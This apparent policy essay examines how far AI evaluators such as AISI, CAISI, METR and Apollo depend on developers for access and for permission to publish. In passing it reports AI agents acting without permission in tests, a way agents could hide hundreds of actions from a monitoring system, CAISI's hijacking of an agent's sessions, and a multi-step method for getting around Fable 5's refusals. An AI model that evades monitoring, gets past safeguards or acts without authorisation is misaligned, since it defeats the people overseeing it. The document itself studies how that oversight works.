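A tester that chooses its own questions can still depend on whoever controls the model. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) distinguish authority over the design of a test from authority over the infrastructure it needs, including computing power, data, funding and access to models. In the 12 projects they examined, all of which evaluated AI in African settings, evaluators who had authority over the design but not the infrastructure were at most partly independent.

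This finding is partly true by definition, because the definition of independence behind it includes being able to keep testing without a supplier's approval. The sample is also small, and AISI has far more money and staff than most of these projects. But even with more money, AISI cannot get an unreleased model if its developer refuses to share it.

### Laws that can reach a company

A government cannot legally compel a foreign intelligence service to produce its source, but it can legislate over a company in its own jurisdiction. Illinois, for example, requires large AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check that they comply with its rules on managing catastrophic risks, as Charnock and colleagues note in their paper on embedded assessments. Companies that sign the EU's code commit to giving independent evaluators sufficient access, information and time.

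Britain has less power over the leading developers because most of them are American. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a developer might then release the model there late or not at all. The EU can make the same demand with less risk of this because its market is much larger.

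The American government can also obstruct AISI's access to new models. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share them with AISI before release, but it reversed this decision, according to an October 2026 Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). AISI therefore needs the goodwill of both a foreign government and the companies. CAISI does not have this problem with American developers, although it would still need new legislation to compel them to share their models.

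### Which parts of the vetting problem carry over

Testers find it hard to confirm which version of a model they have, much as an intelligence service finds it hard to check a human source's identity. When information about training is missing, it is also hard to establish how the model came by its answers. Testers depend on the developer for both kinds of information, as the Americans depended on the BND for Curveball's background.

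Reliability is different because the tester can measure much of it directly. American analysts could judge only whether Curveball's story was plausible, whereas a tester can build a network and see whether a model can break into it. Doubts remain about models that recognise a test and about dangerous abilities that nobody has managed to bring out, but access to Curveball would also have left some doubts about him.

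The vetting problem applies most fully to questions about the developer's own conduct, such as whether its monitoring works, what its internal tests found and what its models have already done. On these questions, a tester without access to the company's records and staff is in much the same position as the Americans before 2004. Such a tester should therefore be more confident in its own finding that a model can do something dangerous than in the company's assurance that its staff would notice and stop the model.

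## The terms of access, and how evaluators say they work

Agreements between developers and testers specify which models and records the testers may examine. They can also specify who reads a report before publication, what the developer may remove from it, and whether the tester may mention the removal. These clauses matter when looking for a chilling effect, since a tester might omit a criticism either out of fear or because its contract forbids it.

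### The government agreements

The US AI Safety Institute began its testing partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. By May 2026 its successor, CAISI, had renegotiated both agreements and signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that the agreements allow CAISI to evaluate models before and after release and carry out related research. A spokesperson described the revised agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic as memoranda of understanding, which US intelligence agencies also use with foreign partners.

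The Commerce Department said the revisions reflected instructions from the Commerce secretary and President Trump's AI action plan. Axios does not report which clauses changed, so it is unclear whether CAISI gained or lost freedom to publish.

The terms of the British memoranda are less clear. OpenAI calls its agreements with both institutes voluntary in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), which means no law required it to sign. That does not establish how either side can end the agreement, and a voluntary agreement can still contain a binding promise of confidentiality.

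These accounts deal mostly with what the testers may examine. For both institutes, they leave open several questions about publication:

- whether the developer may read a draft, and how long it has to respond;
- whether it may remove material or only comment on it;
- whether the tester may tell ministers what it cannot tell the public;
- whether the tester may disclose that the developer removed something.

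AISI has reported results for GPT-6 Astra with the cyber safeguards off, and for a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. Its agreement with OpenAI therefore cannot completely ban it from publishing results from versions that the public cannot use. But readers cannot tell whether AISI needed OpenAI's approval to publish these results.

CAISI's findings have also reached the public through the company. In 2025 OpenAI gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user, so that the testers could learn how it was built. After the release they attacked it and found two previously unknown vulnerabilities, which they combined with another kind of attack to take over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI described this work that September as an example of how the partnership had improved its security. A company has less to lose from announcing a weakness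 when it can present it as the start of a repair, so the example is weak evidence of what would happen if CAISI wanted to publish a fault that OpenAI disputed.

Private evaluators' terms are much better documented than those of government testers, and are the nearest available comparison. But OpenAI lists its work with AISI and CAISI separately from its contracts with private evaluators, so the government bodies may have quite different terms.

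### What private evaluators sign

*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) includes extracts from OpenAI's contracts with private evaluators. An evaluator may use its work in non-commercial research and academic publications, but must first submit the text to OpenAI and get written approval. It also needs written permission to disclose confidential information. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the extracts do not limit its power of approval to those two grounds.

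The broad definition of confidential information includes OpenAI's unreleased models, their outputs, and any work the evaluator produced by using them. A version of a model counts as unreleased if the public does not have that version on the proposed publication date, even if other versions are public.

Suppose an evaluator finds in March that a version without safeguards can help someone design a pathogen, and in April OpenAI releases a version with safeguards. The March result stays confidential because OpenAI never released the version that produced it. The result also stays confidential if OpenAI cancels the release because of it. The evaluator therefore needs OpenAI's consent to publish findings it could not have obtained from a public version. Under one of the extracts, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets.

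The contract's terms are also confidential. Before OpenAI published the extracts, an evaluator under such a contract might not have been free to tell a journalist that the company had to approve its report.

In practice, OpenAI has approved reports by several evaluators, including METR's on GPT-5 and Apollo Research's on o1, an earlier model. But a right of approval makes it harder to detect whether evaluators are censoring themselves. Unlike a flat ban, it lets the company approve favourable results and delay the rest. The published record would then look the same as if the evaluator had withheld unfavourable results out of fear.

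OpenAI offers to pay all its private assessors and says that payment never depends on the results. Some assessors decline the money but still need access to the company's models.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR refuses payment, which makes its account of the Hugging Face inquiry especially useful. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) records what OpenAI supplied and when, and how many times the company commented on the text. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee working under contract to METR carried out the inquiry. They took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at about $400,000, to analyse the data.

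On 29 July 2026 METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions for an inquiry. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for inquiries of this kind. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test its agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour, and also chose the dates the inquiry would cover. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of the company's own investigation, so the public had to rely on OpenAI for information on those subjects.

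The evaluators had planned to spend two days on site. They started with about 80 transcripts, each a record of what one agent did and how it reasoned, and received about 200 more during the visit. The full archive of messages between agents arrived late on the last day. They wrote in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions.

On 3 August METR's evaluators sent OpenAI a proposal for more complete data. OpenAI preferred to continue with the existing records because assembling the rest would take much longer. METR agreed, provided it could describe the gaps. During a second visit, on 5 and 6 August, the evaluators found signs that they had only a minority of the relevant activity, and they said so in their next draft. OpenAI repeated their analysis with a larger sample and put the share at roughly 30%. It then invited them back on 15 and 16 August and gave them about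 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. By the end they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board central to the inquiry.

If the inquiry had stopped after two days, its report would have been based on less than a third of that activity. OpenAI may have supplied more records partly because METR was free to report what was missing. METR does not claim that this was the reason. OpenAI was still investigating the incident itself, and some records may not have been ready.

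OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of its scope and terms. It allowed at most 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report to the company had contained over 100. It also removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. To protect readers, the two sides agreed that METR would state on the first page whether OpenAI had removed anything important that they could not agree how to describe in the text. METR's published statement says that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond what the report notes.

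OpenAI sent comments or redactions on 2, 12, 20 and 24 August. In response, METR corrected errors and edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. METR published the report on 26 August. OpenAI released its own account of the incident the same day, which METR had not seen in advance.

The closest thing to direct testimony about a chilling effect is a footnote in which METR wrote that its work depends on strong relationships with companies. During the inquiry, it knew it might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. METR said these considerations "impacted judgment calls we made while navigating the drafting, editing and redaction process", but that it stood by its substantive claims and conclusions.

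This confirms that concern about future access affected how the evaluators handled the report. It does not show that they removed any criticism, because METR does not identify the judgement calls and outsiders cannot compare the drafts. A change of tone may also make a report more accurate. If fear did change the report, METR's account suggests that it affected the wording and emphasis but not the central findings. That fits the earlier model, in which a tester publishes a grave finding but may soften a lesser one.

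The footnote also makes METR's praise harder to interpret. The report calls the exercise an excellent precedent and thanks OpenAI for being forthcoming. The evaluators had good reason to be grateful, because OpenAI ended up giving them far more data than it first offered, but they also had an incentive to praise the company because other developers would read the report.

METR and Redwood accepted stricter terms for another project at OpenAI during the same weeks. From 21 July to 11 August, each sent one researcher to test the company's system for monitoring its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the conditions. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, who had to use company devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary. The company could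 redact sensitive information from the summary, and this time the evaluators had no independent right to disclose that it had done so.

The summary still contained serious criticism. Among other vulnerabilities, the researchers had found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The summary appeared on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. OpenAI said it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, though METR and Redwood had not checked this. The delay may have been a sensible precaution while OpenAI made the fixes, but the summary is too brief for readers to judge what else the full report contained.

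### Promises of editorial independence

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence". The same month, evaluators published an open letter asking for, at minimum, independent control of their findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI. The signatories evidently thought retaliation was a serious enough danger to mention, though the letter does not prove that any company had retaliated.

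The terms the companies sought in the negotiations that followed were less generous than their promises. In October Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the discussions, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Both were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October, one of the sources said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on. The companies feared that evaluators would pass trade secrets to rivals. A third person, who knew of past dealings with the companies, told Reuters that the information a developer wants to protect can be what a reader needs to judge a model's risk.

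Reuters also saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Reuters did not identify the company, but the clause resembles the extracts that OpenAI published a year earlier.

Both companies disputed parts of this account. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said it redacts confidential information and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications. But for new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve their reports while the two sides got to know each other.

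Under Anthropic's distinction, a new evaluator must go through a period in which the company approves its work before it gets the freedom that established evaluators have. It therefore has the most reason to avoid offending Anthropic in its first few reports. Anthropic had chosen Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, but was still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report.

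One measure under discussion to prevent leaks would stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. If the rule applied to whole organisations, each would depend on a single developer for access, which would make a chilling effect more likely. If it applied only to individual employees, a large organisation could still send different people to different developers.

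Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence and a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know "whether explicitly or implicitly" that they give something up for their access. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, also claims that evaluators face implicit pressure. Chowdhury's remark is credible because she knows the field, but she did not identify a finding that had been changed. METR's footnote is better evidence because the evaluators were describing their own work.

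### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Evaluators also depend on a company's employees, who can tell them which records exist and what they mean. Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact at the company during the Hugging Face inquiry.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces the researchers' posts. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He pointed out that "talking to METR was my job", and believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor how AI agents think. Balesni said the company had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as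 an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, the three said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

OpenAI gave a different account on 9 October. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* quotes a note from OpenAI's research leaders, who said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on sensitive information. They also referred to a serious breach of trust beyond anything in the researchers' letter, but did not say what it was. They denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns and said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising them.

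The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported an allegation that the three fired researchers had shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* noted that the Wall Street Journal did not connect this with the Hugging Face inquiry. The AI commentator thezvi wrote in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI maintained the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group.

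Nobody outside OpenAI can decide between these accounts without the findings of its investigation. A company must be able to dismiss people who give away its secrets, and it may have good reasons not to discuss individual employees. But the dismissals could discourage other staff from talking to METR whichever account is true. An employee who does not know what the three did wrong cannot tell which conversations with METR are safe, and the cautious response is to have fewer of them. An evaluator might then miss something important even if it never held back a criticism. OpenAI's leaders replied that many of its researchers already worked productively with outside safety organisations and that it was finalising contracts with more of them.

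### The November 2026 assessments

OpenAI announced the new agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. IT Pro reported that OpenAI connected the agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump and leading AI executives had signed that voluntary accord in September. It calls for independent evaluation but does not specify how companies should arrange it.

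Apollo disclosed the most about its terms. The commentator thezvi quotes them at length. Six of its researchers will spend four months inside OpenAI, looking at whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the company would notice. They will publish two reports under these rules:

- **Redaction.** OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.
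- **Attestation.** Apollo may not publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.
- **Explaining omissions.** Apollo may describe how redactions affect its conclusions. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and how it limits the findings.

Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo could report this if it found the gap in the system's logs or OpenAI confirmed it. Otherwise it could write that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, but presumably could not repeat what the engineer had said. The rule has a sensible basis, since an employee may be mistaken, but informal remarks can be valuable. The bluntest warning the CIA received about Curveball came from a BND representative over lunch, and the BND would not have confirmed it.

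OpenAI also controls much of what Apollo sees. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that access covers only agreed claims, particular models and set periods. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, though it promised not to do so just because the information is unfavourable. It chooses which employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names. If any other employee approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee who wanted to tell Apollo something embarrassing about OpenAI would therefore have to do so with the company's knowledge, only weeks after the dismissals.

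The other three agreements differ in length and purpose:

- METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI acknowledged that this was narrower than METR's own proposal.
- Transluce has six weeks to review the company's alignment tests, and may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
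- Goodfire will analyse the inside of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers improve them, though it also plans to publish findings.

In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told public radio that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) objects mainly that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and, in many cases, approves each member of their teams. In response to the criticism, OpenAI said that the industry had no standards for embedded assessments, that it expected the relationships to deepen, and that assessors could ask to speak to employees who were not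 on the approved list.

The access falls short of what Altman promised, but Apollo's publication terms are better than those in the 2025 contracts, which kept their own terms confidential. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, Apollo considered OpenAI's permission to explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the deal. Critics could attack the interview rules in detail only because Apollo was free to disclose them.

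### Comparison with the control principle

The evaluators' terms work in much the same way as the control principle between intelligence services, but some of them restrict the supplier too.

| Arrangement | What the supplier may restrict | Who decides | May the recipient say that something is missing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control principle | Any use or further sharing of supplied intelligence | The supplying service | The rule gives no such right |
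| OpenAI's 2025 contract extracts | Confidential information, including results from unreleased models | OpenAI, by written approval | The extracts give no such right |
| Hugging Face inquiry, 2026 | Any non-public information | OpenAI | Yes, in an agreed statement |
| Review of OpenAI's monitoring, 2026 | Sensitive information | OpenAI | Not independently |
| Apollo's assessment, from November 2026 | Confidential evidence and unconfirmed remarks by staff | OpenAI, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Yes, with an explanation of the effect |

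The 2025 contracts come closest to the control principle. They cover the evaluator's own results as well as anything OpenAI provides, much as the principle covered an English court's own summary of American reports in the Binyam Mohamed case. An AI evaluator may find this harder to accept than an intelligence service would, because the evaluator produced the results through its own experiments.

Apollo's terms depart from the principle by ruling out one motive for secrecy. A supplier of intelligence can refuse without giving a reason, but OpenAI needs a reason other than embarrassment. This will be difficult to enforce, because a record that reveals a fault may also reveal how the company trains its models, so OpenAI could have both a sound commercial reason and embarrassment as motives for the same redaction. Apollo could object if it suspected that the commercial reason was an excuse, but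 it would still want OpenAI to invite it back.

The right to mention an omission is easier to use, and it lets readers rely more on reports that contain no warning. Suppose a company removes an important finding from 10 of 100 reports. If evaluators may say that something was removed, even without revealing what it was, readers know which 10 to distrust and can rely more on the other 90. Without that right, readers have to assume that any of the 100 reports has a one-in-ten chance of missing an important finding.

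In both systems, the law can also override limits on disclosure. The Court of Appeal did not treat the control principle as absolute, and one of OpenAI's contract extracts allows disclosures that a law or court order requires. The evaluator must try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. Under this clause, a legislature could require evaluators to publish certain findings without waiting for companies to rewrite their contracts.

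### From private evaluators to civil servants

METR's footnote is strong evidence that dependence on access can influence even capable evaluators who take no fee from the company and have strong professional reasons to be candid. AISI's staff also rely on voluntary access, so the same thought has probably occurred to them, but they may not respond to it in the same way or to the same degree.

A government tester has more leverage over developers than a private evaluator does. A developer that stopped working with METR would face bad publicity. If it stopped working with CAISI, it could also anger the department responsible for American export controls. In either case, ministers or legislators might respond by making testing compulsory. Government testers may also be able to brief ministers on unpublished findings, whereas a private evaluator bound by confidentiality may have nobody else to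 tell. How much this helps depends on whether the government agreements limit what testers can share with the rest of government, which the public accounts leave unclear.

In other respects civil servants have less freedom than private evaluators. They usually need clearance to publish from superiors who may want investment from the company being tested or good relations with its home government. A private evaluator can turn down a contract it dislikes and explain why in public, while an official who disagreed with an agreement's terms would normally have to argue the point internally. AISI's access has also depended on American policy, since the Trump administration for a time asked developers to withhold unreleased models from it.

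Officials are also much less likely to write a footnote like METR's. If no AISI or CAISI report contains one, that may be because their staff feel no such pressure, or because a government department would never let them admit it. The private accounts are also incomplete, because evaluators with confidential contracts may be unable to describe their experience at all. Those who have spoken had terms that allowed it, and their terms may be better than average.

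Freedom of information laws in both countries offer another way to find out, although they have exemptions for commercially sensitive material. The most useful documents would be the clauses on review and publication, followed by the drafts that companies returned with comments. Even without those, AISI and CAISI could state in each report the dates on which a developer saw the text and whether it asked for anything to be removed. METR did this for the Hugging Face inquiry without revealing any of OpenAI's secrets.

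## The record of access given, delayed and withdrawn

Because AISI's agreements with developers are voluntary, its access depends on what the companies send. In 2024 most of them sent little. By the spring of 2026 AISI was routinely testing leading models before release, but that September at least one was released without AISI testing it first. That was probably due more to the US government, which is not a party to AISI's agreements, than to anything AISI had published.

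### From promises to routine testing

In June 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to their models for safety research. That November he hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where governments and leading developers made a non-binding agreement that governments should help to test new models before and after release.

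The companies were slow to give AISI early access to their models. In April 2024 Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given anything close to it. Preparing an unreleased model for outside testers takes staff time and creates security risks, and a company with no legal duty to do it can keep putting it off. The other companies are very unlikely to have been punishing AISI, since it had published almost nothing about their models.

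Access improved within months. Anthropic let AISI test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it in June 2024, and late that year AISI and its American counterpart published joint tests of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through such tests. According to Westminster Brief, a minister told the House of Commons on 20 May 2026 that AISI was one of the only labs that had "engaged with all the frontier companies" before they deployed their models. "Engaged" could mean anything from a conversation to a full test, but the minister specifically included Anthropic's Mythos, the model that worried governments most at the time.

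AISI's legal position did not change. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether it would get statutory powers, a minister replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, as Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records. That approach does not help AISI, whose main job is to test models before anyone uses them.

### The export order of June 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic released two closely related models. Mythos 5, which is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, went only to approved organisations. Fable 5 went to the public, with training and filters meant to make it refuse such work. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that AISI was one of a handful of organisations that had access to both before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

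On Friday 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad. Hendrix (2026) notes in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* that the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic turned both models off for every customer, so nobody outside the company could use either one.

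The order was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for a particular export. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, explained in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the government can also treat giving a foreigner access inside the United States as an export. Officials therefore needed no new law and did not have to publish their reasons.

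A research paper on bypassing Fable 5's safeguards apparently prompted the order. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the paper at Anthropic's request, described the method in iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*. The researchers gave the models code containing security flaws and asked for a security review, but Fable 5 refused. They then asked the models to fix the code and, through several manual steps, turned the results into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris argued that Anthropic could not prevent this without making its models worse at fixing bugs. She and 41 others signed a letter asking the government to lift the order.

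The order's terms covered AISI's British staff as much as a hostile government. The commentator thezvi claims in *The Once And Future Fable #4* that the US National Security Agency also lost its access to Mythos because of the order. If so, the order was too broad to show much about the US government's opinion of any particular user.

The administration eased the restrictions in late June by letting Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 "trusted" American organisations, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026). ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* notes that the government later lifted the controls, after Anthropic had tightened its safeguards and offered American officials more early access. Early access was therefore part of what Anthropic gave the American government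 to get its models back on sale. AISI also wanted early access, but it had no power to take the models off the market.

### Voluntary cooperation under pressure

The administration had officially chosen a voluntary system. According to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*, an executive order issued that June provided for companies to share models with the US government 30 days before a wider release, and ruled out turning this into a licensing regime. But at the end of the month, OpenAI executives said no such process existed yet.

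Shortly after a competitor lost its two best models over a weekend, OpenAI agreed to the administration's request to limit the release of GPT-5.6. It would supply only a small number of partners the government had approved, according to a source cited in Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* for CNN. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff this was "not our preferred long term model".

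White House officials continued to describe the arrangement as voluntary. One told Quartz (2026) that decisions on releases "rest entirely with the companies". But two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration now decided which organisations could use the most advanced models, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. Both accounts could be accurate in a narrow sense, because a company that fears an export order may agree to a request it could legally refuse.

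### Mythos 5.1

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without letting AISI test it. ITPro described this as the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of testing one of its models before release. The Financial Times, which broke the story, reported that similar American organisations had received the model, and that British officials saw signs of a "wider protectionist shift" among US technology companies. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that some in Britain feared only Washington would eventually review the most advanced models.

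In August, AISI published findings about Mythos 5 acting without permission during tests. Less than a month later, AISI did not get the next version, and the timing looked suspicious.

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, gave Parliament a different explanation in a letter published that month. He said Anthropic had made clear to AISI that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic's launch announcement also said the model was available only to a set of American organisations. The company added that it was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad "as quickly as possible". It did not say whether the government had required the restriction or Anthropic had chosen it.

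The Cabinet Office replied to the press reports by pointing out that AISI had just tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most powerful model, before its public release. So British access to American models had not ended, but the Cabinet Office did not explain why Anthropic had behaved differently from OpenAI.

### The White House request and its reversal

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior administration official told Politico that the United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before sharing the models with partners (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The official said this had been "our policy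 with every new frontier model", because the developers were American companies.

Two days before the report, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. President Trump met the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, in New York the same day. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, took the request to mean that AISI would not test these models before release.

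Politico's report of the request relied on unnamed sources, and the British official who confirmed it to Bloomberg was also anonymous. The White House did not reply to questions, and both companies declined to comment. The British confirmation makes the report more credible because it came from the other side of the arrangement. But the wording of the request is not public, so it is unclear whether the companies received a firm instruction or a polite suggestion, which would have put much less pressure on them.

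Even a short delay could harm AISI's work. If a company shares a model with Washington 30 days before release and American officials take three weeks to test it, AISI has nine days left. By its own earlier estimates, that is enough for automated tests but not for its most thorough assessments, which can take several weeks. If the American tests overrun, AISI may not see the model until after its release, too late to persuade the company to fix a fault first.

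On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind and would let developers share models with AISI before release. Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions, according to The Straits Times. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reported the same change but also relied on the Telegraph, so it is not separate confirmation.

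Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI regained access after 17 days. Seventeen days is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, and the restriction may have lasted longer. If the American official was right that the policy applied to every new model, it could already have been in force when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1.

On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said on the record that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Ministers had never confirmed that AISI had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1, and Narayan did not confirm it either. The Indian Express reported that he described a relationship of trust with the United States, but added that anyone who depends on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

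### Access since October

AISI has continued to receive OpenAI's models. It had a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra for the Zero Energy test, which it reported on 1 December. It plans to run the test on other companies' models, according to The Jakarta Post.

Access to Anthropic's models is less clear. In an answer printed in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), the Foreign Office said on 3 December that AISI had strong relationships with developers "including Anthropic" and still tested the world's most capable models before deployment, but it did not name any model. The MP had asked whether the foreign secretary had talked to the Americans about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next model and about proposals to let the US government halt AI development on safety grounds. The Foreign Office mentioned regular talks on AI but did not say whether either subject had come up.

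The table sets out what officials, companies and journalists have said about AISI's access to the main models of 2026.

| Model | Release | Did AISI have it before release? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | June | Yes | A minister in the House of Lords |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September, US organisations only | No | AISI, citing Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | Early September | Yes | The Cabinet Office |
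| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly not | Press reports based on unnamed sources |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Limited release from 30 September | Unclear, but tests were under way by 12 October | The AI minister |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | By early December | Yes | OpenAI and AISI |

No Anthropic model appears in the table after September. AISI may have tested one without announcing it, or Anthropic's pause may have left AISI with nothing new to test. But the public record does not yet confirm that access to Anthropic's models is back to what it was in June.

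In October OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to support a British government biosecurity programme with up to £200 million in credits for using their models, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. This gives ministers another reason to stay on good terms with two of the developers whose models AISI tests, although the credits don't go to AISI's budget and probably cost the companies less than their face value.

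### Whether Anthropic was punishing AISI

There are at least four plausible explanations for why AISI missed Mythos 5.1, and they make different predictions.

| Explanation | What one would expect | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic was punishing AISI for its August findings | AISI loses access, but other foreign organisations keep theirs | Anthropic said no organisation outside the US had the model |
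| The US government wanted to test models first | Foreign testers wait, whichever company built the model, and regain access when Washington allows it | The reported request covered two companies, and the reported reversal came from Washington |
| Anthropic feared another export order | Anthropic restricts its model to Americans without a formal order, and is more cautious than OpenAI | Anthropic kept the model in the US while OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra |
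| American companies were becoming protectionist | Several companies cut access for commercial reasons, and the restrictions last | AISI was testing a Google model by 12 October, and OpenAI went on supplying models |

The most useful evidence is Anthropic's statement that nobody outside the United States had the model. It came from the company under suspicion, but a false statement would have been risky because any foreign organisation with access could have contradicted it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a company punishing AISI would also exclude every other foreign organisation, and an 80% chance that American policy would lead to the same exclusion. Someone who initially thought punishment and American policy were equally likely explanations should then put the chance of punishment at about 11%.

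OpenAI's behaviour also counts against a general rule that testers lose access when they criticise a developer. AISI published its study of GPT-6 Astra's unauthorised attacks in late September, when the White House request was already in the news, and OpenAI later gave AISI a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic might be less tolerant than OpenAI, but its public statements don't suggest a quarrel. On 4 December its head of UK and Ireland wrote to MPs that the company greatly valued its work with AISI (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). The letter is weak evidence, because a company would probably write that whatever it thought.

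The timing is also weak evidence of a link. AISI published unwelcome findings about leading models in August, September and December, so a withdrawal in the second half of 2026 would probably have come soon after one of them even if the two were unrelated.

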